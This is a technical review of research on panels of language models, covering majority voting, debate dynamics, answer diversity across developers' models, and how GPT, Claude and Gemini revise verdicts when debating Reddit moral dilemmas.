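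(0.9 · 0.7 · 0.7) + 2 · (0.9 · 0.7 · 0.3) + (0.1 · 0.7 · 0.7) = 86.8%

The vote is 10 points more accurate than the average member and 3.2 points less accurate than the best one. Each of the weaker models would need an accuracy of more than 75% for the vote to beat the strongest. Weighting the votes can't produce a gain either, because with the best weights for these accuracies, the vote always follows the strongest model. Mixed panels can therefore be less accurate than their best member, as many were in the experiments with stronger controls, even if the models share no errors.

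On questions with several options, the vote's accuracy also depends on whether the wrong answers match. With the three independent models at 80% accuracy, exactly one is right in 9.6% of cases, and the other two outvote it if they give the same wrong answer. If their wrong answers differ, the vote is a three-way tie, and a random choice is right a third of the time. The vote scores 90.9% if the wrong answers match in 60% of these cases, as on Helm, and 91.7% if they match in only a third. For a panel this small, how often models fail together matters more than whether their wrong answers match, but Kim and colleagues' main figures measure only the matching.

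*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is a real example of both problems. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so some model had the right answer to most of the questions the vote got wrong. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Fifteen models with independent errors would reach 95% by majority vote even if each were only 70% accurate. The paper attributes the vote's low score to correlated errors, though weaker members probably also lowered it.

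Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy can matter more than variety. In a simulated job market, employers hired the applicants whom humans rated highest more often when they used recent models from five companies than when they used randomly chosen models, even though the recent models' errors were more alike. Similarly, in the regression on mixture-of-agents systems, the proposers' quality had a larger effect than their diversity.

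### Debate as a martingale

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, used a mathematical model to explain why debate often fails to beat a vote.

In one model of debate, each participant's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. The probability that a participant gives an answer is that answer's share of its total count. Each participant then adds one count for every answer the panel gave, including its own. Suppose five identical participants each start with 6 counts for the right answer and 4 for wrong ones, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the expected new belief in the right answer is (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), still 60%. A round with four right answers raises it to 67%, and a round with two lowers it to 53%.

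In general, if S is a participant's total count, p its chance of being right, n the number of answers it reads and p̄ the average chance that they are right, then

expected new p = (S · p + n · p̄) / (S + n)

If p̄ equals p, the expected new value is p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which goes up and down but on average stays the same. The rule from *Learning from Self-Debate*, used in the section on stronger controls, extends the rule above by adding the participant's own critique of the arguments.

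The result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that p̄ = p, which holds if all participants are identical and everyone reads everyone's answers. The second is that participants respond only to the number of answers on each side, so a right answer with a clear proof counts no more than a wrong guess. The theorem leaves out arguments, so it can't show that they are useless.

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this theorem with one by Hu and colleagues, which makes different assumptions and allows debate to beat a vote. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) keeps the counting model but gives more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are more likely to be right, beliefs then improve on average from round to round. In the same framework, more varied first answers raise the panel's initial chance of success but don't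 change what happens afterwards. A vote could also benefit from that better start.

The accuracy of a vote can also change while the average belief stays constant. In the example with five participants, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, each participant is still right 60% of the time on average, but a vote on the new answers is right only 67.5% of the time. The same chance outcomes now influence all the participants, so their errors are no longer independent. In this model, a debate among copies slightly lowers the accuracy of the final vote.

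### Testing the martingale

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of one model at a time on seven sets of questions. These are the average scores in percent:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote did better than debate with both models, even though the debates used several times as many answers. But with Qwen, the vote's lead over two rounds of debate came entirely from 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote scored 99% and debate scored 76%. The two methods were nearly equal on the other six sets.

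How a program extracts the final answers can also change whether voting or debate scores higher. With Choi and colleagues' extraction method, voting scored 94.0% on GSM8K and debate scored 88.7%. With the method from Du and colleagues' original experiments, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%.

As direct evidence for the martingale, Choi and colleagues plot the participants' average accuracy over five rounds and describe the lines as essentially flat. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible sentence endings, Qwen's accuracy barely changed, from 79.0% to 78.7%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. The plots also start at round 1, although elsewhere in the paper the first answers are round 0. On arithmetic, a single copy of Qwen scored 81.4%, while the five participants averaged 54.0% in round 1. If round 1 follows the first exchange, that exchange lowered arithmetic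 accuracy sharply, which a martingale would not predict.

By contrast, Ferreira and colleagues found that debate participants changed wrong answers to right ones more often (7.6% of cases) than right answers to wrong ones (4.0%). Good arguments could produce this pattern, but so could simple conformity, which can make individual models more accurate without making the panel more accurate than a vote. For example, if five participants who are each right 60% of the time all adopt the majority's answer, their average accuracy rises to 68.3%, but the result of the vote doesn't change.

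Conformity can't explain everything, though, because the same teams often corrected a wrong initial majority. In those cases, either a minority must have persuaded the other members, or those members must have found the right answer themselves.

### Mixed panels in the martingale model

The main theorem doesn't cover mixed panels, because a strong model reads answers that are worse than its own on average, and a weak model reads better ones. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and show in an appendix that the panel's pooled belief is still a martingale if all participants have the same total count and read everyone's answers. The stronger of two models then loses as much as the weaker one gains, as in the earlier example with models that are right 80% and 50% of the time.

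The total count measures how hard a participant is to sway. If the stronger of these two models has a count of 20 and the weaker one a count of 5, their expected accuracies after reading both answers are 78.6% and 54.3%, and the average rises from 65% to 66.5%. If the counts are reversed, the average falls to 63.5%. A mixed panel can therefore improve on average without any arguments if its better members are also harder to sway. In both cases, though, the stronger model's expected accuracy falls below its initial 80%.

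The "heterogeneous" participants in one experiment by Choi and colleagues were copies of Qwen with different personas, such as a doctor or a lawyer, so the experiment provides no evidence about mixing models.

### Echo chambers

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS conference, analyzed how repeated answers influence a debate. In their framework, a model first infers the idea behind a question and then writes an answer that fits this idea. If x is the question and z₁ to zₙ are the answers it has read, the weight it gives to an idea θ is proportional to

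P(θ) · P(x | θ) · P(z₁ | θ) · … · P(zₙ | θ)

Each answer a model reads multiplies the weight it gives to the ideas that fit that answer. Suppose a model starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the right idea over a wrong one, then reads answers that are each twice as likely under the wrong idea. The odds fall to 9 to 8 after three answers and to 9 to 16 after four, at which point the model favors the wrong idea. In this calculation, the effect is the same whether the four answers come from independent sources or from copies that repeat one misconception.

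Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of similar answers grows, a single idea comes to determine what a model writes next. They also prove that when the panel consists of copies of one model, the probability that the favored idea changes between rounds approaches zero as the panel grows. Their third result is that the expected accuracy of the debate falls as more participants share a misconception. The proofs assume that the question and the other answers influence what a model writes only through the idea it infers from them. The first two results concern very large numbers of answers or participants, so they don't give the size of the effect in a panel of three.

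In their experiments, models repeated an answer more often when more of the 11 responses they read contained it. Passing on only the five most different responses weakened this tendency.

In theory, mixing is attractive if the new models don't share the old misconception. Estornell and Liu doubt that this condition holds, because developers train their models on much of the same data. Their tests are consistent with that doubt. They ran six-participant debates on four benchmarks, using either six copies of one model or three copies each of two models. In 11 of the 12 mixed cases, the score fell between the scores of the two same-model debates, and in the other it was below both.

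| Panel | BoolQ | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 88 |
| Llama 3 8B | 78 | 70 | 55 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 65 | 51 | 19 |
| GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 | 82 | 73 | 56 | 76 |
| GPT-3.5 and Mistral | 83 | 69 | 52 | 56 |
| Llama 3 and Mistral | 80 | 69 | 49 | 22 |

The median gain from mixing models is zero, measured against the average of the two same-model debates. The largest gain was 15.5 points, for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on arithmetic, but the pair still scored 12 points below GPT-3.5's same-model debate. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, all three mixed panels scored 3 to 5 points below the average of their two same-model debates. One would expect a gain on this benchmark if different models corrected one another's misconceptions.

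### Effective channels

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, are more optimistic about mixing. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, they argue that a panel's potential depends on K, its number of effective channels, which are sources that don't repeat one another. Two participants that reason in nearly the same way provide only one channel.

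The model divides the information needed to answer a question into independent pieces. Each channel reveals any given piece with probability a, which Yang and colleagues call the complementarity rate. A piece stays hidden only if every channel misses it, so the expected share of the uncertainty that remains is at most

(1 − a)ᴷ

With a = 0.3, one channel leaves at most 70% of the uncertainty, two leave at most 49%, four 24% and eight 6%. If 16 copies of one model amount to only two effective channels, two truly different models could guarantee the same 49% limit.

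The formula explains why the first few participants help most, but it sets a limit on the missing information, not on the error rate. A panel can vote for a wrong answer even when a member has the right one, as happened in the test on Colombian law. The formula also assumes that channels reveal the pieces independently, so it doesn't account for facts that all models tend to miss. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that such facts are common.

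Nobody can observe K directly. Yang and colleagues estimate it from embeddings of the participants' answers, using the same formula as the Vendi Score. On ARC, a set of science questions, the estimate didn't rank the panels in the same order as their accuracy:

| What differs among participants | Estimated channels | Accuracy of the vote (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 | 81.3 |
| Personas | 1.35 | 81.5 |
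| Models | 1.25 | 83.8 |
| Models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5 |

Using personas made the answers look more varied than using different models did, but personas alone added almost no accuracy. Variety among the right answers predicted accuracy much better than overall variety did. But part of that link is probably automatic, because a panel with more right answers has more room for variety among them.

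### Two diverse participants against sixteen copies

Yang and colleagues' best-known result is that 2 diverse participants can match or beat 16 identical ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on seven benchmarks and looked for the smallest team of each kind that matched 16 copies with the same prompt.

| What differs among participants | Vote: team size and score | Debate: team size and score |
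|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 (65.3%) | 16 (65.5%) |
| Personas | 8 (65.4%) | 12 (66.1%) |
| Models | 4 (67.3%) | 4 (66.3%) |
| Models and personas | 2 (67.7%) | 2 (67.9%) |

The teams of two differ in both models and personas, and teams that differ only in models need four participants to reach the same result. The baseline of 16 copies is the average of three runs, one per model, so the weakest model lowers it. A team of two can leave out that model, which could raise the team's score even if mixing had no effect.

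Yang and colleagues plot the voting results of each model's copies for all seven benchmarks, but they give exact figures for each model only for formal logic. On that benchmark, two participants with different models and personas scored 38.9% in debate, while 16 copies of Mistral, the best single model in debate, scored 44.4%. In voting, the diverse pair scored 48.4%, while 16 copies of Qwen, the best single model in voting, scored 44.4%. The claim therefore holds against the best single model for voting on this task, but not for debate.

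The table below uses the same data for a comparison in which only the models change. All participants have the same default prompt, and "best" is whichever single model scored highest at each team size.

| Participants | Best single model, vote | Mixed, vote | Best single model, debate | Mixed, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45.2 | 45.2 | 34.9 | 34.1 |
| 4 | 42.9 | 47.6 | 35.7 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 43.7 | 47.6 | 40.5 | 49.2 |
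| 12 | 44.4 | 48.4 | 42.1 | 48.4 |
| 16 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

With four or more participants, the mixed team led by 4 to 6 points in the vote and by 6 to 9 points in most of the debates. This supports mixing models, since the comparison is with the best single model at the same team size. However, the result comes from only one task with 126 questions, and the margin of error on each difference is about 12 points if the scores are treated as independent. The vote did at least as well as the debate in four of the five mixed teams, which agrees with Choi and colleagues' results.

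When the participants also had personas, the mixed team's lead in debate grew to as much as 14 points, but in the vote it ranged from −1.6 to +4.0 points. Personas helped the single-model votes too. With personas, 16 copies of Llama reached 54.8%, about the same as the best mixed debate.

Ferreira and colleagues' experiments contradict the idea that personas generally help. Across 23 small models, giving three copies of a model nearly identical personas lowered their debate accuracy by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA and 4.3 on GSM8K. More varied personas did less harm but still didn't beat having no personas. The persona descriptions may account for some of the disagreement with Yang and colleagues, who used roles such as an expert mathematician. Ferreira and colleagues chose extreme ones, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles.

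## Measured diversity of answers before and after debate

Most of the studies so far treat varied answers as a means to accuracy. But variety is useful in itself when many responses are acceptable, as with a request for a metaphor or a research idea. Combining different developers' models can provide that variety only if their first answers differ and the differences remain after the debate, so evidence about first answers alone is not enough.

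### First answers in ReConcile

Chen and colleagues compared the first responses of ReConcile's panel using BERTScore, on which lower scores mean more varied responses.

| First responses | Average similarity | Lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 | 0.874 | 0.849 and 0.889 |
| Three copies of ChatGPT | 0.910 | 0.905 and 0.918 |
| Paraphrases of ChatGPT's responses | 0.940 | 0.936 and 0.945 |

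Every pair of different models is less alike than every pair of ChatGPT copies, so the direction of the result is clear. Its size is harder to judge because the scores appear to be raw. If they were rescaled with a floor of 0.85, for example, the three averages would be 0.16, 0.40 and 0.60.

The scores are weak evidence of whether the models took different positions. Paraphrases normally keep the original meaning, yet here they score 0.06 below a perfect match. The gap between the copies and the mixed panel is only 0.036, so differences in wording could account for all of it. The responses also seem to come from StrategyQA, where three models can take only two positions, yes or no.

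How often models give the same final answer is better evidence of how much their positions differ. Chen and colleagues report that models in the mixed panel agreed less often before debate than those in the same-model panels. But each question has only one right answer, so at least one model is wrong when two disagree.

### Open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests that have no single right answer. They took 100 such requests from chatbot users and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they discuss in detail. They embedded the responses and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair.

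Responses from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average. They warn that a group of models may not be truly diverse if its members have similar training.

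The same data also provide some support for mixing models. Responses from a single model were even more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The distribution Jiang and colleagues report implies an overall average of about 0.86 for copies of one model, so using a second model would lower the similarity by 0.04 to 0.15. Their example of two models giving an identical response, a motto for a social media page, involves two Qwen models from Alibaba, so it doesn't show models from different developers converging.

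Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these similarity scores are less alarming than they look. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of responses to different requests, which are only 0.1 to 0.2. Two responses to the same request share a topic and often a length and format, which raises their similarity even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted responses from the original study by idea and found that those with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. For example, a response that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief can easily score that high.

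Between 20% and 32% of these pairs of responses with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence. In the original study, responses to the same request exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some convergence remains to be explained, but those pairs came from the same model. The least similar pairs of different models scored 0.71, about the same as responses with different ideas. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different sets of models and requests.

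To examine the ideas directly, Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and had a language model record what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 90.2% of the responses from 43 open models in the original study. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so these figures probably overstate how repetitive the models are in general. Neither group measured how varied people's answers to the same requests are, and people might also repeat the river often, since it is a very old metaphor for time.

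Models from different developers can produce answers that are barely more varied than those from copies of one model. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) gave optimization problems to Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The average distance between independent solutions was 0.315 for the three different models and 0.312 for copies of one model. One problem asked for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of itself. GPT-4o gave the same constant function in every run and Gemini's answers were nearly as repetitive, so only Claude's answers varied much between runs.

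### What ordinary debate does to this variety

*Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured diversity with and without debate. Its mixed panel had five models from five developers: Llama 3.1 8B from Meta, Mistral 7B from Mistral AI, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, Gemma 3 12B from Google and OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI.

The panel worked on two benchmarks. In LiveIdeaBench, each model receives a single scientific keyword and proposes a research idea. In MacGyver, the models propose practical solutions using limited materials. One problem involves hiding valuables from a tall toddler using a shoebox, an empty DVD case, duct tape, a decorative pillow and a bookshelf.

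In each session, five models answer a request, debate for two rounds and submit final answers, from which a judge model picks a winner. Nguyen and colleagues then calculate the Vendi Score, the effective number of distinct answers, for the winners of five separate sessions on the same request. This inter-session diversity ranges from 1 to 5. It measures how much the result changes when someone repeats the whole debate, not how much the participants disagree at the end of one. In the control, called voting, the judge picks one of the five models' first answers.

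Debate raised the average quality score, assigned by another language model, from 79.2 to 85.6 on LiveIdeaBench and from 78.8 to 84.1 on MacGyver. Inter-session diversity fell from 3.41 to 3.29 (about 4%) on LiveIdeaBench and from 2.89 to 2.63 (about 9%) on MacGyver. The quality comparison is unequal because each debate produces 15 answers and the control only five. A judge choosing among 15 independent answers instead of five might find a better one without any discussion.

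Nguyen and colleagues stress the loss of diversity, but their same-model experiments make that loss look less serious. The table shows inter-session diversity for the mixed panel and for two same-model panels, each made up of five copies of one of its members. The last column is for a modified form of debate.

| Task and panel | No debate | Ordinary debate | Modified debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveIdeaBench, Qwen3-8B copies | 2.58 | 2.47 | 3.04 |
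| LiveIdeaBench, Gemma 3 12B copies | 2.66 | 2.44 | 3.51 |
| LiveIdeaBench, five developers | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.91 |
| MacGyver, Qwen3-8B copies | 1.52 | 1.48 | 1.67 |
| MacGyver, Gemma 3 12B copies | 1.66 | 1.60 | 1.82 |
| MacGyver, five developers | 2.89 | 2.63 | 3.08 |

On LiveIdeaBench, the mixed panel's diversity score was 0.79 above the average of the two same-model panels before debate and 0.84 above it afterward. On MacGyver, the gap fell from 1.30 to 1.09. Mixing the models therefore added much more diversity than debate removed. The mixed debate also scored about 3 points higher in quality than debate among copies of Gemma, the better of these two models. Nguyen and colleagues did not run same-model debates with the mixed panel's other three models, and one of those might have done better. But among the four models they did test this way, the highest diversity score was only 2.72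 on LiveIdeaBench and 1.72 on MacGyver.

Longer debates increase both the gain in quality and the loss of diversity. With copies of Qwen3-8B on LiveIdeaBench, going from one round to five raised quality from 69.9 to 78.0 and lowered diversity from 2.54 to 2.38. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate also increased agreement when they made a model's first answers more random. On MMLU-Hard, agreement after three rounds was 87.2% with the more random setting and 90.1% with the usual one, so debate removed most of the added variety.

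Nguyen and colleagues argue that separate sessions can produce varied results only if the participants in each session stay different from one another, but their proof assumes the crucial step. If all five models in every session adopted the answer of one member chosen at random, they would agree completely within each session, yet results would vary across sessions as much as the models' first answers did. Convergence within a debate makes repeated debates more alike only if those debates tend to converge on the same kinds of answer. The measured losses in diversity suggest that this happens, but only to a limited extent.

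Ann and colleagues make the stronger claim that variety collapses as soon as models read one another's complete solutions, but the drop they report is evidence about merging solutions and doesn't show that debate has the same effect. They write that the average distance between solutions falls from 0.315 before interaction to 0.229 after it. In their detailed results, the lower figure is for mixture-of-agents, after one model had merged the proposals, and the figure for debate is 0.312. On five of the seven tasks for which they classified the merged answers, the merging model copied the best proposal at least 80% of the time.

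### Instructions that keep answers apart

The modified debate in the table gives each participant a standing instruction to think analytically, emotionally, critically, practically or by analogy with other fields. In each round, a participant also reads only the two answers whose embeddings are furthest from its own, instead of all four as in ordinary debate.

With models from five developers, this raised diversity to 3.91 on LiveIdeaBench and 3.08 on MacGyver, higher than even the panel's diversity without debate. Quality was 1.3 points lower than in ordinary debate on LiveIdeaBench and almost unchanged on MacGyver. Nguyen and colleagues also describe cases where the more unusual answers ignored part of the request.

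Diversity seems to depend on which answers the participants read. Copies of Qwen3-8B with the same thinking instructions scored 2.75 for diversity on LiveIdeaBench when they read the two most similar answers, 2.88 when they read two random ones and 3.04 when they read the two least similar.

The modified debate probably added variety as well as preserving variety that ordinary debate would have removed, because its thinking instructions also make the first answers more varied. The panel without debate didn't have those instructions, so a fairer control would give them to all five models and let the judge choose among their first answers. Instructions can also matter as much as the choice of models. On LiveIdeaBench, copies of Gemma in the modified debate scored 3.51, higher than the mixed panel of five developers' models in an ordinary debate, but on MacGyver the mixed panel stayed well ahead.

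A higher diversity score based on embeddings may not mean more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one such score nearly tripled across all the models' responses, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues have some evidence that their measure does better. For each of 40 requests, human annotators compared five answers from ordinary debates with five from modified ones, and they judged the modified set more varied for 35 requests. The annotators did not compare mixed panels with same-model panels, so part of the mixed panel's higher score could still reflect differences in style.

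### When agreement is a loss

If a question has one right answer, variety is useful mainly at the start, when it makes it more likely that one of the models finds that answer. Once the panel has recognized it, the other answers are no longer needed. ReConcile's mixed panel disagreed more at the start than the same-model baseline, but it agreed on all or nearly all questions by the third round, while the baseline still had not agreed on 13% after the fourth. Such convergence is a success if the panel settles on the right date for a question about dates, or on the best available solution to an optimization problem with a clear score. GPT-4o's constant function was the best solution that any of the three models found, so a panel that agreed on it lost variety without lowering its score.

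When a question has several defensible answers, agreement can remove useful variety. A person who asks for a research idea five times gains little from five versions of one proposal, even if each is slightly better written. If many people each ask once and get versions of the same proposal, none of them would notice the repetition, but together they would see a much narrower range of ideas.

On political questions, a panel can also lose the facts behind the different views. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split news articles into short facts and gave each participant some of the facts and an initial yes-or-no position on the issue. They measured the variety of positions directly, as

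H = −Σ p(θ) log p(θ)

where p(θ) is the share of participants who hold position θ. With six participants, H is 0.69 for an even split, 0.45 if one disagrees with the other five, and 0 if all agree. Rewording an argument doesn't change H, which makes it a better measure of disagreement than text similarity. Among copies of GPT-4.1, it fell in every round.

Wan and colleagues also tested a mixed panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. After three rounds, its members' responses still contained 59.8% of the facts most important to the issue, compared with 35.7% for a panel of three GPT versions. Wan and colleagues conclude that mixing models slows the loss of facts, but the mixed panel probably did better than the GPT panel because it contained two models that lose fewer facts. Panels of Gemini 3 copies kept 62% to 65% of these facts and panels of Qwen 3.5 copies kept 70% to 72%, depending on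 which responses each copy could read, while panels of GPT-4.1 copies kept at most 32%.

The mixed panel's responses also became more similar, with BERTScore rising from 0.233 to 0.303. These scores are on a different scale from ReConcile's, so only the direction of change is comparable. They also don't measure whether the models' positions converged, and the main measurements of positions come from copies of GPT-4.1. Telling participants to be stubborn kept their positions much further apart but hardly changed the number of facts retained, so continued disagreement doesn't mean that a panel has kept the evidence behind it.

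## Debates between models on moral dilemmas

Researchers can measure how often models disagree about a moral dilemma at first, how often debate ends the disagreement, and which model changes its verdict, but they usually can't measure accuracy because most dilemmas have no answer key. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) reports these measurements for debates between OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Debate ended most disagreements, but the result depended heavily on which model went first and on how the prompt described the goal. The study didn't include debates between copies of the same model, so we can't tell how much of this came from mixing developers.

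### A thousand disputes from Reddit

The dilemmas come from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit community where people describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they behaved badly. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from the first three months of 2025, which the models had probably not seen in training. They kept the 1,000 posts on which commenters disagreed most. The models had to choose one of the community's five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is at fault, both are, neither is, or the post doesn't give enough information.

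Parallel debate, which the paper calls synchronous, follows Du and colleagues' procedure. Two models separately give a verdict and a short explanation, then revise at the same time. The debate ends when their verdicts match, or after four rounds. In sequential debate, or "round-robin", the models take turns, so the second has read the first one's verdict before it gives its own. The standard prompt tells the models that their first priority is the "correct" verdict and that they shouldn't switch just to reach agreement.

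In one sequential debate, all three models discussed a man who had saved money to move house and didn't want to spend it on a trip to Disneyland in Florida. His girlfriend had called the trip a dealbreaker. Gemini went first and blamed the girlfriend. Claude blamed neither of them, because they simply wanted different things, and GPT agreed with Claude. Gemini repeated its verdict in the second round, blamed both partners in the third for not finding a compromise, and agreed with the other two models in the fourth.

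### Agreement before and after debate

The table shows the results of the parallel debates as percentages of the 1,000 dilemmas. The last column is an estimate of how often two models' first verdicts would match by chance if each model assigned its overall mix of first verdicts to the dilemmas at random.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
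| Claude and GPT | 66.1 | 24.5 | 9.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6 | 29.0 | 17.4 | 45.4 |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0 | 38.5 | 11.5 | 35.8 |

The shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103%, so at least one of them is wrong. The 11.5% of dilemmas on which they never agreed also appears in the paper's appendix. If that figure is right, either the share they agreed on at once should be 50.0% or the share they agreed on later should be 35.5%. With either correction, debate settled about three quarters of their disagreements, compared with 72% of those between Claude and GPT and 63% of those between GPT and Gemini.

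Claude and GPT initially disagreed on 339 dilemmas. Debate brought them to agreement on 245 and left 94 unresolved. Claude changed its first verdict on 282 dilemmas and GPT on only 31, so at least 214 of the 245 agreements came from Claude alone changing its verdict. Claude also changed its verdict in at least 37 of the 94 unresolved cases.

The revision rate is the share of dilemmas on which a model changes its first verdict. It looks low for some models because it includes the many dilemmas on which the models already agreed in the first round. The last column excludes those dilemmas. It shows a range for Claude and Gemini because their rate of first-round agreement is uncertain.

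| Model and opponent | Revision rate, all dilemmas (%) | Revision rate, disputed dilemmas (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT against Claude | 3.1 | 9 |
| GPT against Gemini | 0.6 | 1 |
| Claude against GPT | 28.2 | 83 |
| Claude against Gemini | 34.1 | 68–73 |
| Gemini against GPT | 41.2 | 89 |
| Gemini against Claude | 33.3 | 67–71 |

GPT changed its verdict on only six dilemmas when it debated Gemini. Debates with GPT therefore mostly tested whether the other model would adopt GPT's view, and the final verdicts largely resembled GPT's first ones. GPT blamed the other party in about four fifths of its first verdicts, while Claude and Gemini did so in just over half. When Claude debated GPT, its two most common changes were from blaming both sides, or neither, to blaming only the other party.

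These numbers don't show that GPT had better arguments. Claude might have changed its verdict just as often if GPT had defended the opposite position equally firmly. One could test this by assigning GPT's verdicts at random and checking whether Claude still followed them.

### The effect of speaking first

GPT seemed resistant to changing its verdicts in parallel debate but was easily swayed in sequential debate. When Claude answered first, GPT agreed immediately in nearly 90% of cases, compared with 66% when both answered independently. When GPT answered first, Claude agreed immediately in only 40% of cases, well below 66%, so reading GPT's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree. Gemini immediately agreed with whichever model answered before it in roughly 90% of cases.

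Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted one statistical model to all their debates to separate a model's attachment to its own verdict from its tendency to follow others. Each possible verdict v gets a score, and the probability that a model chooses v is proportional to the exponential of that score:

score(v) = θ + φ + α · 1(v = own last verdict) + β · n_prev + γ · n_now

Here θ is the model's general preference for verdict v, and φ is how well v fits the particular dilemma. n_prev is the number of times v came up in earlier rounds, and n_now is the number of earlier speakers in the current round who chose v, which is always zero in parallel debate. α measures inertia, while β and γ measure conformity. The table shows the fitted effects as odds ratios, the factors by which each term multiplies the odds of choosing v.

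| Model | Own last verdict (α) | Each mention in earlier rounds (β) | Each earlier speaker this round (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 8.27 | 1.29 | 8.68 |
| Claude | 4.49 | 1.47 | 1.05 |
| Gemini | 2.83 | 1.01 | 5.21 |

If GPT is otherwise undecided between two verdicts but gave one of them in the last round, the probability that it repeats that verdict rises from 50% to 89%. If GPT has no earlier verdict but the previous speaker chose one of the two, the probability that GPT chooses the same one rises to 90%. For Claude, the previous speaker's choice raises this probability only to 51%.

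GPT tends to follow another model before it has given its own verdict but rarely changes that verdict afterwards, so its conformity and inertia are compatible. Adding interactions between inertia and conformity considerably improved the statistical model's fit. The main estimates became smaller, but GPT still had the most inertia, and GPT and Gemini still conformed far more than Claude to earlier speakers in the same round.

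When all three models debated in sequence, they reached consensus on virtually every dilemma. Nearly 90% of debates ended in the first round when Claude spoke first, whatever the order of the other two. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, over 70% of the dilemmas ended with a verdict against the other party, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. Because a different speaking order could lead the models to agree on a different verdict, their near-total consensus is weak evidence of which verdict they would support independently.

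### Prompts and shared values

The models also revised their verdicts more often in a variation where Sachdeva and van Nuenen told them that consensus was as important as correctness. GPT's revision rate rose fivefold against Claude and eighteenfold against Gemini, although it still revised less than its opponents. The researchers also tried an adversarial prompt. The table shows the share of dilemmas on which each pair never agreed.

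| Pair | Standard prompt (%) | Equal weight on consensus (%) | Adversarial prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 9.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |
| GPT and Gemini | 17.4 | 7.3 | 23.9 |
| Claude and Gemini | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.4 |

The main text of the paper gives the first two figures for Claude and Gemini in the opposite order, so it is unclear whether asking for consensus slightly raised or lowered their agreement. For GPT and Gemini, asking for consensus removed more than half of the deadlocks. It didn't always help, partly because both models answer at the same time, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen found cases in which the two swapped verdicts.

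When models agreed on a verdict, their reasons were usually more similar. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each explanation with up to five of 48 values, such as "Personal autonomy" or "Empathy and understanding". The overlap between two explanations is the number of values they share divided by the number of distinct values across both. If each has five values and they share three, the overlap is 3/7, or 0.43.

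| Pair | Overlap when verdicts agree | Overlap when verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.42 | 0.27 |

In debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, the overlap in the values the models cited rose by 30% to 60% from the first round to the last (from 0.35 to 0.45 for Claude and GPT, for example). It rose much less in debates that stayed unresolved. After changing its verdict, Claude or Gemini often cited values of personal liberty that GPT had raised first, while GPT most often adopted "Empathy and understanding" from Claude.

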